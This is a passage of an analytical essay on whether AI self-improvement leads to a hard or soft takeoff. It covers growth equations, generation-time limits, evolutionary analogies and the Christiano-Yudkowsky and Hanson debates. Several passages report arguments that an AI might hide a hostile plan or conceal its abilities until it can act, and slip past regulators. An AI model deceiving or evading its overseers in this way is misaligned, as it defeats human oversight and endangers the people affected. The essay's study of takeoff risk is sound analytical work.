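Forethought illustrates the threshold with AIs that write research papers. At first, one AI writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same computers can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two AIs finish in a month and a half. If the number of papers needed keeps rising by half, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, and efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. If the second doubling takes six papers instead, the two AIs need three months, and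 if the number keeps tripling, the third doubling takes four and a half months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but doublings speed up only if the number of papers needed rises by less than a factor of two each time.

In the continuous model, each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the last, which is about 0.71 times for p = 1.5 and 1.41 times for p = 0.5. If the first doubling takes a year and p = 1.5, the next three take about 8.5, 6 and 4 months, and the infinite series of doublings takes about 3.4 years in total. With p = 0.5, the next three take about 17, 24 and 34 months, and the total time grows without limit.

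### How wide is the keyhole?

Growth stays exactly exponential only if p = 1, which requires λ = β. Economists call this a knife-edge case. There is no obvious reason why the benefit of extra researchers should exactly match the growing difficulty of ideas, so the model supports Yudkowsky's claim that progress probably wouldn't stay exponential once AI did the research.

But a takeoff is soft if it lasts years or decades, even if it isn't exponential. The table shows how long ten doublings of efficiency, or roughly a thousandfold gain, would take with different exponents.

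| p | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Ten doublings, if the first takes a year | Ten doublings, if the first takes a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 75 years | 6.2 years |
| 0.9 | 1.07 times | 14 years | 14 months |
| 1 | the same | 10 years | 10 months |
| 1.1 | 0.93 times | 7.5 years | 7.5 months |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times | 3.3 years | 3.3 months |

If the first doubling takes a year, even the path that leads to infinity takes more than three years to produce a thousandfold gain. If the first doubling takes a month, most of the paths produce that gain in about a year or less. The starting speed, which depends on k, therefore matters as much here as the exponent. An exponent of 0.9 or 1.1 gives much the same result as an exponent of 1, so a fairly wide range of exponents produces roughly exponential growth over a thousandfold gain.

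The exponent makes the most difference late in the process. With p = 1.5 and a first doubling of a year, the tenth doubling takes 16 days, and all the later ones together take 39 days. If dangerous abilities appeared only after the tenth doubling, people would see three years of progress and then have a few weeks to respond. Nobody knows how many doublings separate human-level AI from superintelligence, so we can't tell from the model which part of the curve matters most.

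Yudkowsky's other branch, in which progress peters out rapidly, doesn't follow from the model either, because with p below 1, growth slows but never stops. It can also be very fast at first, even as it slows. In a Forethought example with r = 0.7, the first doubling takes a month and the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes about thirty times better in a little under a year.

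A commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that the equation for compound interest has a constant that can take any value, and no value separates fast growth from slow. *Why AI may not foom*, a reply posted on LessWrong, adds that rabbit populations and bank balances also grow exponentially, and people manage both. Its example is an AI that matches all the world's AI researchers after 80 years of human research. If it then does a year's worth of research each year, its software improves by only 1/80 a year at first, and at that rate doubling takes more than half a century.

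That result depends on the assumption that the quality of AI software is proportional to the years of research behind it. Forethought estimates, very roughly, that human researchers were already doubling the efficiency of AI software every six months. An AI that only matched those researchers would also double it every six months, about a hundred times faster than in the essay's example. The two cases use the same reasoning and differ only in the assumed starting speed.

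Yudkowsky replied to objections of this kind in the comments, writing that an AI will be either so slow that something is holding it back or so fast that it explodes, because the speeds that people find manageable are a small part of all possible speeds. Similarly, most of the universe is too hot or too cold for people to live in. This argument concerns k instead of p, and it would be strong if k could be anything. But another commenter pointed out that people will do the early work of improving the AI, perhaps for many years, and that it will depend on the human economy for parts even afterwards. The first doublings should therefore happen at about the pace of AI progress at the time, and only later ones can move far from human speeds.

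People might also steer growth towards the keyhole on purpose. Forethought suggests they could restrict AI research when progress seems too fast and relax the limits when it seems too slow, as many governments did with lockdowns during the COVID pandemic. Growth could then stay close to exponential even if λ and β were quite different. Steady growth therefore needn't be a coincidence, though maintaining it this way would require much better control over AI research than any government has today.

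### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, any growth that is faster than exponential reaches infinity. Ord shows that this is a result of using a power of A. He replaces kA^p with an unspecified function f(A), which gives the rate of improvement at each level of ability. At that rate, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up the times for all the small gains gives the date of the singularity:

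**t\* = ∫ dA/f(A), from the starting level to infinity**

If this total is finite and f(A) is always positive, A reaches infinity at time t\*. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. If the total is infinite, A can grow without limit but is finite at every date.

The function A log A fails the condition, so A never reaches infinity, but it still grows faster than any exponential. The logarithm of A grows exponentially, so A grows as an exponential of an exponential. If the logarithm doubles every year, A goes from 10 to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million, and then 10 million billion after four years. Anyone living through this growth would find it abrupt.

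The roboticist Hans Moravec had already explored the border between the two kinds of growth in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003). He found that a growth rate of A times roughly its logarithm gives no singularity, but that squaring the logarithm produces one. Multiplying the unsquared version by the logarithm of the logarithm gives a triple exponential, which is still finite at every date, and one can keep adding further nested logarithms without producing a singularity. If the growth rate is a plain power of A, any exponent above 1 produces a singularity, though it may be a long way off. In Moravec's equation, it takes a hundred times as long to arrive with an exponent of 1.01 as with an exponent of 2.

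Ord thinks that research could plausibly progress at a rate of A log A, where A is the number of AI researchers. This would happen if each researcher's productivity rose slowly, with the logarithm of the group's size, because researchers can use each other's ideas. Ord accepts that this is a narrow case, since duplicated effort or harder ideas could easily push growth below that rate. His stronger reason to expect very fast but not infinite growth is that feedback takes time.

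### Why the length of each round matters

The equations so far describe smooth change, as if an AI could improve itself at every instant. In practice, an AI has to train a successor, or change its own program and test the result, before that improvement can help it make another. Ord compares this to a microphone that picks up sound from its own speaker. If they are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. We hardly notice such short steps, but one round of AI improvement may take months or years.

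Ability can reach infinity in a finite time if it grows continuously, but not if it grows in steps that each take some minimum time. The continuous equation dA/dt = A², starting from A = 1, reaches infinity after one unit of time, say a year. If an AI instead adds A² to its ability once a year, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 in five years. A is still finite after any number of years, because it has only had that many finite increases. The same is true for any other rule that gives finite increases, as long as the generation time has some minimum.

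The time A takes to double can hide this. A doubles almost eleven times in the fifth year of the example, or about once every five weeks on average. The doubling time keeps shrinking towards zero after that, although the loop still takes a year. Ord therefore recommends that AI companies measure and report their generation times, especially for the long training runs that produce new models.

His main theorem covers loops whose length can change. Let T₁ be the time that the first round takes, T₂ the time for the second, and so on. A reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, the loop meets both of these conditions:

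1. The generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total (the Zeno condition).
2. The gains from all the rounds add up to infinity (the boundlessness condition).

If the generation times add up to infinity, only a finite number of rounds fit in before any given date, and a finite number of finite gains can't make A infinite. If the gains have a finite total, A can never rise by more than that total. But if the generation times have a finite total and the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many rounds fit in before some date, and by then their gains have carried A past every finite level.

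To meet the Zeno condition, generation times must shrink quickly enough that their total is finite. Rounds of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, add up to one year, so infinitely many fit into that year. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, also get shorter, but their total grows without limit. The size of the gains matters little. The total gain grows without limit if every round adds the same amount, and even if the rounds add 1, then 1/2, then 1/3, and so on.

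Ord shows how sharp the conditions are by comparing two loops. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A, and there is no singularity. The second loop does have a singularity, even though its nth round adds only 1/n to A and takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, which is only very slightly shorter.

But the loop without a singularity is much more dangerous. If A starts at 1, it reaches a number with more than 600 digits in just over two years. In the loop with the singularity, A has only reached about 3 by then, and it takes about a century to reach infinity. Whether a process has a singularity is therefore a poor guide to how fast it will grow over the next few years.

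### Solomonoff's doublings, with and without a floor

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff (1985) built one of the first mathematical models of the self-improvement loop. He assumed that the cost of computing was halving about every four years. Once there were as many AI computer scientists as human ones, he reasoned, research would go twice as fast and the cost would halve in two years. The same money would then buy more AI researchers, who would make computers cheaper still.

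Solomonoff's equations reach infinity, but the date depends heavily on how much people spend on AI. If a year's spending buys, at the starting price, as much AI labour as the whole human computer science community supplies, the equations reach infinity after about 4.6 years. With a tenth of that spending they take 11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.5. Solomonoff warned that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down. In the 11-year case, he expected the effective size of the computer science community to grow at least 100-fold, which he compared to a century of inventions arriving in a single year.

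Ord gives a simpler version, in which AI does all the research that makes computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, at which point computers are infinitely fast.

Suppose now that each round takes at least three months, perhaps because engineers need that long to make and test new chips. The first four doublings are unaffected and take 3.75 years in total. After that, speed doubles four times a year. Computers are 32 times as fast as at the start when the fourth year ends, and 512 times as fast a year later. With this minimum, speed grows exponentially instead of becoming infinite, but it still multiplies by 16 every year, which would take eight years at the original pace.

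A shorter minimum generation time would give much less protection against a hard takeoff. If the minimum were a week, speed could double 52 times in a year, increasing by a factor of more than four quadrillion, though a real process would reach other limits long before that. A minimum generation time always prevents a singularity, but it prevents a hard takeoff only if it is long enough.

The generation time depends on the kind of improvement. Ord's examples are decades for a new way of printing chips, months for better methods of training a model, and seconds for changes to the software tools around a model. He expects the shortest loops to run out of improvements quickly, because each one changes only a small part of the system. Forethought is more hopeful that the longer loops could speed up. If better algorithms halve the computing needed for a training run, a three-month run takes six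 weeks, and further gains could shorten it again. But a company could instead use those gains to train a larger model in the same three months, so efficiency doesn't automatically reduce the generation time.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. He finds it plausible that an explosion would have several phases. Progress would begin as an exponential at the pace of human research, then accelerate as AI took over the work and shortened each generation. Once generations couldn't get any shorter, growth would be exponential again, but at a much higher rate, until ability levelled off near an upper limit. Only the second phase would be faster than exponential, but it could still account for most of the danger, since it would move the world from human speeds to machine speeds.

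### The scale can change the curve

An equation for A needs a way to measure A, and the growth model avoids the hardest part of this by measuring efficiency. As Ord points out, it therefore describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. In the model, the number of AI researchers keeps growing, but each is only as good as before. He suggests that this may make it a cautious estimate, since AI could also do research on making itself smarter. But an unlimited supply of today's AI researchers might still be bad at tasks whose results are hard to grade.

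The same progress can also be exponential on one measure and linear on its logarithm, as with Elo ratings in chess, so every claim that AI progress is "exponential" or "faster than exponential" depends on the measure used.

Singularities depend much less on the scale. When a quantity goes to infinity, its logarithm goes to infinity on the same date. Ord calls two measures "similar" if neither can grow without limit unless the other does, and proves that similar measures always agree about whether there is a singularity. The mathematics is therefore more reliable about whether there is a singularity, though nobody expects a literal one, than about the shape of the curve before it.

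Even a singularity can be harmless if the measure that goes to infinity is narrow. Engineers often measure how long a system runs between failures. An AI that fails once in 10 tasks succeeds 90 percent of the time, and one that fails once in 1,000 succeeds 99.9 percent. If an AI stops failing, its average time between failures is infinite, but its success rate is only 100 percent. Ord thinks the same could happen with a popular measure from the AI evaluation group METR, the length of the tasks that an AI can complete. That length could go to infinity because an AI had become perfectly reliable at routine computer work, even if it still learned more slowly than a person or lacked creativity.

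### Measurements over a limited range

Measuring p over a limited range of ability can't settle whether blow-up will occur, because the blow-up condition depends on f(A) at every level up to infinity. If an AI's rate of improvement more than doubles whenever its ability doubles, then p is above 1 over that range. Suppose that f(A) equals A^1.5 until A has risen a thousandfold. After that, f(A) could continue as A^1.5, in which case A would reach infinity in finite time. It could also change to A log A, in which case A would remain finite at all times, or fall to zero because no improvements are left. Measurements taken before the thousandfold gain was complete would be the same in all three cases.

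Accelerating growth can mislead people in the same way. Ord imagines a measure of intelligence that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next, and 30 percent in the one after. If the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, there would never be a singularity. But an observer who knows only the equation dA/dt = kA^p would conclude that one is coming, because in that equation rising growth rates always lead to a singularity.

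Near the threshold, measurements would also have to be extremely accurate. With p = 1.02, the doubling time falls by only about 7 percent over five doublings, and with p = 0.98 it rises by about 7 percent. Tests of AI ability are far too rough to distinguish these cases reliably. This matters less for takeoff speed, because an explosion with an exponent of 1.02 would be very slow. If the first doubling took a year, growth would take more than 70 years to reach infinity.

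Ord concludes that measurements over a limited range are some evidence about whether an explosion will follow, but cannot confirm it or rule it out without strong assumptions about the form of f(A). He is right about explosions that continue to infinity, but a hard takeoff only has to cover a finite distance, so measurements could be stronger evidence about it. If researchers found that p was 1.5 and that the current doubling took a month, they would have good reason to worry about the next few doublings, whatever happened in later ones.

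### How much depends on the choice of equation

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, shows how easily an assumption can produce the conclusion. He supposes that computers create new knowledge at a rate proportional to their power. He first assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies computing power, because the gains from better algorithms, chip layouts and circuits multiply together. This gives a singularity, in which knowledge becomes infinite in a finite time. He then decided that this assumption was too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete, and tried weaker ones. If power is proportional to knowledge, growth is only exponential. If power is proportional to the square of knowledge, because both the number of computers and the power of each one rise with knowledge, there is again a singularity.

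In all of these versions, computers add to knowledge and knowledge improves computers. That alone doesn't determine whether growth is exponential or goes to infinity. Yudkowsky's keyhole argument has the same weakness. It shows that feedback can change the shape of a curve, but which shape to expect depends on how strong the feedback is.

Forethought gives reasons for using a power law. Easy ideas tend to come first, and each new idea usually improves a technology by some percentage instead of a fixed amount. In many industries, from aerospace to solar panels, costs have fallen by a roughly constant percentage each time total production doubled. These reasons are sensible, but the industry evidence is about production rather than research, and Forethought admits that a mistake in this choice is among the likelier ones that would overturn its analysis. The power law also has no upper limit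 on A and leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments. Either omission could make the equation predict faster progress than would really occur.

Mathematics therefore supports conditional statements. If efficiency A grows at a rate of kA^p with p = 1.5, and the first doubling takes a month, a thousandfold gain takes a little over three months. If every round of improvement takes at least some fixed time, there is no singularity. These results are certain, but whether real AI research satisfies their conditions is an empirical question. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord said that recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, but that prediction goes beyond what his paper proves.

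Self-improvement can be dangerous even without an explosion. Ord considers a case in which AI makes research ten times faster and the speed-up never grows. Progress follows the same curve as before, with no singularity, but a decade of progress arrives every year. A government that needs two years to pass a law would be regulating technology that had advanced by twenty years since it started. A company three months ahead of its rival would have a lead worth two and a half years at the old pace. Safety researchers would have a tenth of the time to study each new generation of AI, and they would fall further behind every year unless AI sped up their work as much as everything else.

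## Do evolution and the idea of a missing ingredient point to a sudden jump?

The growth equations assume that AI improves smoothly, however fast. Some writers instead expect ability to jump at a threshold, from unimpressive just below it to enormously powerful just above it. If they are right, we could learn little about what happens above the threshold by measuring growth below it. Their main evidence is a single case, the evolution of humans from apes.

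### From chimpanzees to humans

Humans and chimpanzees share most of their brain anatomy. The human brain is about four times as large, with a bigger prefrontal cortex and presumably many small changes, but it has no major new part. Yet humans have landed on the Moon, and no chimpanzee has come close to building a car. The argument is that minds in general can gain a huge amount of ability from a modest change in design, so AI developers could stumble on such a change, as evolution did.

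In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) used this history to argue that returns on cognitive investment stay high, meaning that effort put into improving a mind keeps producing large gains as the mind gets better. If returns fell steeply, each improvement in our ancestors' brains should have taken evolution far longer than the one before. But it took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and only 1.8 million from there to us. He sees no evidence in the skulls, tools and campfires that the second step was tiny.

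Yudkowsky also argues from the brain's energy use, which is about 20 percent of the body's total. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19 percent. If extra thinking brought little benefit, the brain should shrink and the body would save the energy. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile. He accepts that this trend may have stopped recently, since Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans.

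Stronger selection for intelligence might have hidden falling returns, but genetics limits how much it could have hidden. If a mutation raises its bearers' average number of offspring by a fraction s, it has a chance of about 2s of spreading through the whole population, which takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations in a population of N. With an advantage of 3 percent and half a million individuals, the chance is 6 percent and the spread takes 875 generations, or some 22,000 years. With an advantage of 0.3 percent, the chance falls to 0.6 percent and the time rises to nearly 220,000 years. If brain improvements had become much less valuable, evolution would almost have stalled. Yudkowsky notes one way around this limit, which is that a tiny gain in intelligence could bring a large gain in offspring if everyone wanted the cleverest mate.

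Luck is another possible explanation, because observers exist only on planets where intelligence evolved, however unlikely that was. But if intelligence requires several very unlikely steps, those steps should, on average, be spread fairly evenly over the history of the planets that complete them. The few million years from *Australopithecus* to humans are about a thousandth of the Earth's age, so such a step is unlikely to have happened in that period.

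The biological evidence therefore gives some reason to doubt that returns fall steeply below human level. Yudkowsky's next step is more doubtful. He infers that a self-improving AI will either get stuck or explode, because it could use each improvement to look for the next, whereas evolution improved brains from outside. In the growth model, linear progress under constant effort means that β is 1. If AI then does the research without duplicating effort, λ is also 1 and p = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, which gives only exponential growth. An explosion would require evolution's progress to have been faster than linear under constant selection pressure. Yudkowsky thinks the record looks linear or slightly faster, but also that selection for intelligence probably intensified, which would explain the acceleration without rising returns. Exponential growth could still be very fast, since evolution is a far slower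 designer than an AI might be, but we can't work out how fast from fossils.

Yudkowsky said he would be astonished if engineers took eighty years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus* and another ninety to reach *Homo sapiens*, because he regards human intelligence as a small addition to what chimpanzees already have. But if that happened, he would suppose the engineers had matched *Homo erectus* by some quite different method. That explanation would protect his theory from the result. It also makes the theory less relevant to language models, which learned to write essays and code without first acquiring the abilities of an ape.

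### A gain that may come only once

Much of the difference between humans and chimpanzees lies outside any single brain. Language lets humans build on what others learned, and there are far more humans than chimpanzees. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, argues that the gap in understanding and technology is, in an important sense, a step from zero to one that cannot happen again. A species starts accumulating knowledge only once. If that step explains most of human power, a better brain or a better AI need not bring another gain of the same size.

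Yudkowsky considered this objection in 2013 and thought that humans might be barely over the threshold. People pass on skills slowly and imperfectly, whereas AIs could copy a complete skill from one to another. He also argued that the printing press and the industrial revolution that followed seem to have brought greater returns than writing, which had already existed for thousands of years. But he admitted that the first 1 percent of the ability to share knowledge might be worth more than the other 99 percent.

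The printing press is a reasonable example of a second large gain but a poor example of a sudden one, because about three centuries separate Gutenberg from the steam-powered factory. Unlike early humans, a model trained on human writing starts with much of what culture has to offer, so it can't gain that again by crossing the threshold. It could still gain from better sharing between copies. We can test this by letting many copies of a model exchange everything they learn. If they did little better than one copy with good notes, Vinding's view would look stronger.

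### What was evolution selecting for?

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) accepts that humans rose quickly but explains it differently. Evolution selected chimpanzees for having offspring, not for science, technology or the ability to accumulate culture. An individual who passed on knowledge gained little, even though the group gained a great deal. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at culture could therefore go unused for a long time, and progress was abrupt once selection began to favour them.

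AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems all along. Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to make than the thing itself, so if the worse version is valuable, somebody will make it first. He expects gradual progress because, in the history of technology, the qualities that engineers are trying to improve have seldom jumped. He also assumes that, for minds, there is a path of increasingly useful systems leading up to the most powerful ones.

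A commenter on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* illustrates the point with the example of a physicist who learns abstract algebra late, to work on a problem in general relativity, and picks it up quickly because of years of related work. A graph of the physicist's skill at algebra would show a jump, but only because the physicist had been trying to learn something else before then.

Ngo is less convinced in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, and asks whether culture would have come gradually even if evolution had been selecting for it. If an animal copies a skill correctly 90 percent of the time, the skill passes along a chain of about ten animals before it is lost. At 95 percent the chain is about twenty animals long, and at 99 percent about a hundred. A steady improvement in copying therefore makes culture suddenly much more useful, whatever evolution is selecting for. A commenter replied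 that some skills are easier to copy than others, as catching a fish is easier to copy than building a house, so each skill might take off abruptly while the number of skills rose gradually.

Ngo imagines an experiment that could in principle settle this, in which people breed monkeys over many generations, always choosing those that seem closest to building a technological civilisation. If the monkeys' progress were much smoother than ours, that would support Christiano's explanation. Ngo leans slightly towards expecting another abrupt rise. Nobody will run this experiment, but training AI resembles it in that developers keep selecting for usefulness, and they can see whether new abilities arrive gradually.

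Developers may also overlook simple improvements, as evolution did. Ngo's example is the neglect of neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* described their limits. Such neglect matters more if insight and computing power multiply each other's effects, because an idea found ten years late would run on much more powerful computers and produce a larger jump. Developers also train AI on tasks they can measure, hoping that other abilities will follow, and an ability they weren't measuring could rise as abruptly as human culture did.

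Ngo gave a 50 percent chance that simple changes would have made animals much better at culture, and a 30 percent chance that people will continually pursue all simple but powerful changes to AI. If Christiano's reply needs both to be true and the two are independent, it has only a 15 percent chance of being right. That figure is too low, because progress can be gradual even if developers miss some simple improvements, as long as none of those would cause a leap to superintelligence. Ngo himself moved only slightly towards a very fast takeoff.

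### Will the worse version matter?

When Yudkowsky answered *Takeoff speeds* in a written exchange with Christiano in 2021, he agreed that a weaker version of any powerful AI will exist first, but said it need not have much effect. For example, the Wright brothers built prototypes before their first aeroplane, but the prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew 80 percent more slowly. No currency with 95 percent of Bitcoin's ideas came out a year earlier and handled a tenth of its transactions. By his reckoning, chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the human brain's machinery, but they have less than a tenth of our effect on the planet.

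He thinks deception and regulation could keep growth ordinary until very late, but they could also make an AI's effects jump even if its abilities didn't. An AI with a hostile plan has good reason to wait if it can hide only 95 percent of the plan, but it may act once it can hide all of it. Likewise, an AI escapes regulatory delays only if it can get around the regulators. These reasons depend on the AI's aims and on how institutions behave, so someone could accept them without believing that intelligence has a missing ingredient.

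The examples show that having 95 percent of the parts doesn't always produce 95 percent of the effect. They are much weaker evidence about how often this happens, because Yudkowsky chose cases that fit. Christiano suggested that jumps are more likely where people have spent little. He guessed that progress in the board game Go would look smooth after accounting for the sudden increase in spending when the AI company DeepMind began working on it. An industry that has already invested trillions of dollars should have fewer cheap jumps left.

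Christiano's best argument in the exchange was that if AI's contribution to improving AI rises smoothly from almost nothing, it must at some point equal the human contribution. At that point, AI research should be going about twice as fast as it would with people alone, and AI's ability should be doubling in roughly a year. He asked why AI would overtake people only once it could double its ability in ten seconds. Yudkowsky replied by asking when exactly our ancestors' intelligence had been as fast as evolution, and doubted that anyone could draw the graph of AI progress that Christiano had in mind.

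A smooth curve has to pass through the human level, but it could be a thousand times higher two days later. Christiano's argument therefore also requires the curve to rise slowly before it reaches that level. There is good reason to expect this, because people do most of the research until then and they work at human speed. This reasoning fails if a late insight changes the method, if a capable AI conceals what it can do, or if people could use AI for research but refuse to, and then change their minds. Christiano said that a hard takeoff would be very likely in that last case.

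Yudkowsky answered that even a smooth feedback loop can have a very short middle stage. People went from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI in about 10,000 years, an instant in evolutionary terms. He compared this to an AI that is mediocre at self-improvement a month before it is great at it. But converting evolutionary time to AI time depends on the period chosen for comparison. Ten thousand years is 0.2 percent of the five million years since *Australopithecus*, and 0.2 percent of the seventy-year history of AI is seven weeks. If the comparison is with the roughly 500 million years since the first brains, the equivalent is half a day. Biology gives no reason to prefer either scale, or to think that either applies to AI.

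Ord notes that AI was already helping to write the code for its successors before it could build a successor unaided. In programming, at least, the earlier, weaker systems were already quite useful. This counts against the view that systems below the threshold are nearly useless, though it doesn't rule out a later jump.

### How high is the threshold?

Yudkowsky's claim about the threshold for self-improvement is more cautious than his scenarios. In 2013 he argued that self-improvement could begin before anyone builds Good's ultraintelligent machine, which surpasses people at everything. Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, he reasoned, so designing a mind can't require genius if there is enough trial and error. For the upper end of the threshold, he imagined an AI equal to the mathematician John von Neumann that explores computer science in more depth and breadth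 than all earlier AI designers. If that system couldn't build something better than itself, he argued, human researchers couldn't either. His median guess for the starting point lay between this system and a program that only makes other programs run faster.

By 2021 he was expressing this view in degrees of confidence. He was sure that an AI well above von Neumann's level would be enough, and less sure at lower levels, though he thought even one below the level of ordinary people might be. This is reasonable, since a system that outdoes all human AI researchers should be able to continue their work. But it might not make the next improvement quickly, and each improvement might not make the next one easier.

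Yudkowsky's own account of the first nuclear reactor shows the difference. In Chicago in 1942, Enrico Fermi's team slowly withdrew a control rod from a pile of uranium and graphite. The neutron level rose and settled after each pull, until one more pull brought the average number of new neutrons per neutron to 1.0006 and the level kept climbing. It doubled only every two minutes, because a small share of the neutrons came out late. In the 28 minutes before the team shut the reaction down, the level doubled about fourteen times, rising about 16,000-fold. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough on their own to reach 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the same rise would have taken less than two seconds.

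Both piles are over the threshold, and only the delay between generations makes one a manageable experiment and the other a disaster. An AI could likewise cross the threshold for self-improvement and still take years to become superintelligent, if each generation needs months of training. The claim that a threshold exists would be hard to defend if AI surpassed the best human researchers at every part of AI research and progress then slowed down. If progress instead continued at a moderate pace, that would cast doubt only on the hard takeoff.

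### A different kind of AI

Language models have improved fairly steadily, which seems to favour Christiano. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that this trend is not relevant, because he expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of AI. He believes there is a fairly simple core of intelligence that language models lack, and offers the human cortex as proof that it exists. In his view, the cortex is more or less one learning algorithm, simple enough for a small genome to specify. People with the same brain design that evolved on the savannah went on to invent farming, computers and rockets. A person operating an unfamiliar robot gets better at it within hours, without any change to their brain's design.

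Byrnes expects such an algorithm to look unimportant until shortly before it becomes overwhelming. He guesses that getting from its first impressive results to superintelligence will take between 0 and 30 person-years of research. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence, puts the same gap at millions of person-years. Byrnes thinks the new AI could learn from scratch in a couple of weeks on about as much hardware as a gaming computer has. The rise to superintelligence would then take two years at most, and might happen within a single training run. It wouldn't need recursive self-improvement, because the AI would be easy enough to improve with ordinary human effort (in Bostrom's terms, its recalcitrance would be low).

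Byrnes expects most of the work to come before the first success because a brain-like AI wouldn't get the head start that language models get by imitating people. It would have to start from nothing, as AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. Reaching the level of a skilled human was hard for AlphaZero, but going far beyond it took little more effort. Byrnes thinks that anything able to stop a brain-like AI short of superintelligence would also have stopped it earlier. A slow takeoff would require a bottleneck that allows impressive work but prevents superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of research, and he can't see what that bottleneck would be.

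That is weak evidence, since Byrnes himself says nobody knows how the cortex works. Practice is one candidate. AlphaZero had a perfect simulation of its games and a clear result after each one. Reed's argument about practice suggests that running a company offers neither. A small genome shows that a short recipe for a learning brain exists, but not that engineers who have half of the recipe will quickly find the rest. Human brains took many thousands of years to invent science, so the algorithm may need a lot of accumulated culture to produce the results Byrnes credits to it.

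An obvious objection is that someone would already have found such a valuable algorithm. Byrnes concedes that such late discoveries are rare but names a few, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also mentioned the Riemann hypothesis, which was then still unproved despite a million-dollar prize. The proof announced in November 2026 supports his point that an answer can exist for a long time before anyone finds it. But the proof was made with Claude, which is built on a language model, and Byrnes had expected language models to remain research aids, like programming tools and search engines. If they can solve a problem that people couldn't solve for more than 160 years, they may well find his algorithm too. Byrnes replies that he would worry about what follows the discovery no matter who or what makes it. But language models would already have changed the world by then, leaving less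 room for a sudden jump from today's conditions.

His argument is hard to test with existing systems, because he too expects steady progress in language models. He does predict that they will never found a company and grow it to a billion dollars of revenue a year without human help. If one did, that would undermine his claim that they lack the core of intelligence. His claim about speed would be wrong if a brain-like AI did useful work and then stayed near that level for years while hundreds of people tried to improve it, but nobody can test this until such an AI exists.

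## Does the lack of a precedent count against the scenario?

Byrnes's theory shares a weakness with most theories of a hard takeoff: nobody can test it until the event it describes is close. Robin Hanson made this weakness central to his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints their posts with their own comments. By Hanson's account, they agreed that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, with almost unprecedented impact and risk. They disagreed about the chance that a single AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1 percent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent. He attributed the gap to the concepts each of them trusted.

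### Testing near and applying far

Hanson's objection begins with how people think about distant things. According to *Near Far Thinking*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, such thoughts tend to be abstract and schematic, and to come with confident predictions. People may therefore feel most certain when they have the fewest details to check. Theories are also very easy to invent, and a theory about the distant future can go decades without being contradicted by evidence.

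In *Test Near, Apply Far*, Hanson recommends testing a theory where we know a lot before using it where we know little. Suppose an astronomer explains the vast empty regions of the universe by a new kind of matter that fills them. Hanson would ask where someone could find or make this matter nearby before putting much trust in the explanation.

This rule doesn't require a past example of the event itself. In *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, Hanson notes that a hammer's length and the mass of its head help determine how hard it hits. We can apply this to a newly invented hammer because we have used the same concepts on many other objects. Hanson calls such concepts "vetted", meaning that many people have tried them on many cases and compared them with data and with rival concepts. He took his own concepts from the study of economic growth, and he objects that the concepts behind the hard takeoff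 had no comparable record on anything else.

Hanson also offered the similar case of Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who proposed in 1962 using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. Six years later his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. Hanson reasoned that if a small group could race ahead of the world by improving its own tools, this one had an excellent chance. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Its tools don't seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson thinks most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

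Yudkowsky was astonished that anyone would compare Engelbart's mouse to a self-improving AI. He thought the two differed largely in how quickly a competitor's output feeds into its next improvement. A mouse helps a programmer without changing the programmer's brain, whereas an AI that improves AI also improves the researcher. The difference is real, but Hanson's point about small insights could apply to AI research too.

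### A forecast from earlier jumps in growth

In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson applied his method to the history of growth. For about two million years our ancestors hunted and gathered, and their population doubled roughly every 250,000 years. The farming population that followed doubled about every 900 years, some 250 times as fast. After the Industrial Revolution, world output came to double about every 15 years, 60 times as fast as the farming population had. Hanson inferred that another such jump would make growth 60 to 250 times as fast.

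Applying those factors to 15 years gives a doubling time of three weeks to three months. Hanson wrote "a week to a month", which is somewhat faster than his factors imply. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critical essay, quotes a later version of his forecast in which the economy doubles every few months or faster. If the change came as gradually as the Industrial Revolution, he expected output to be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal. It might then grow a million-fold in the next two years.

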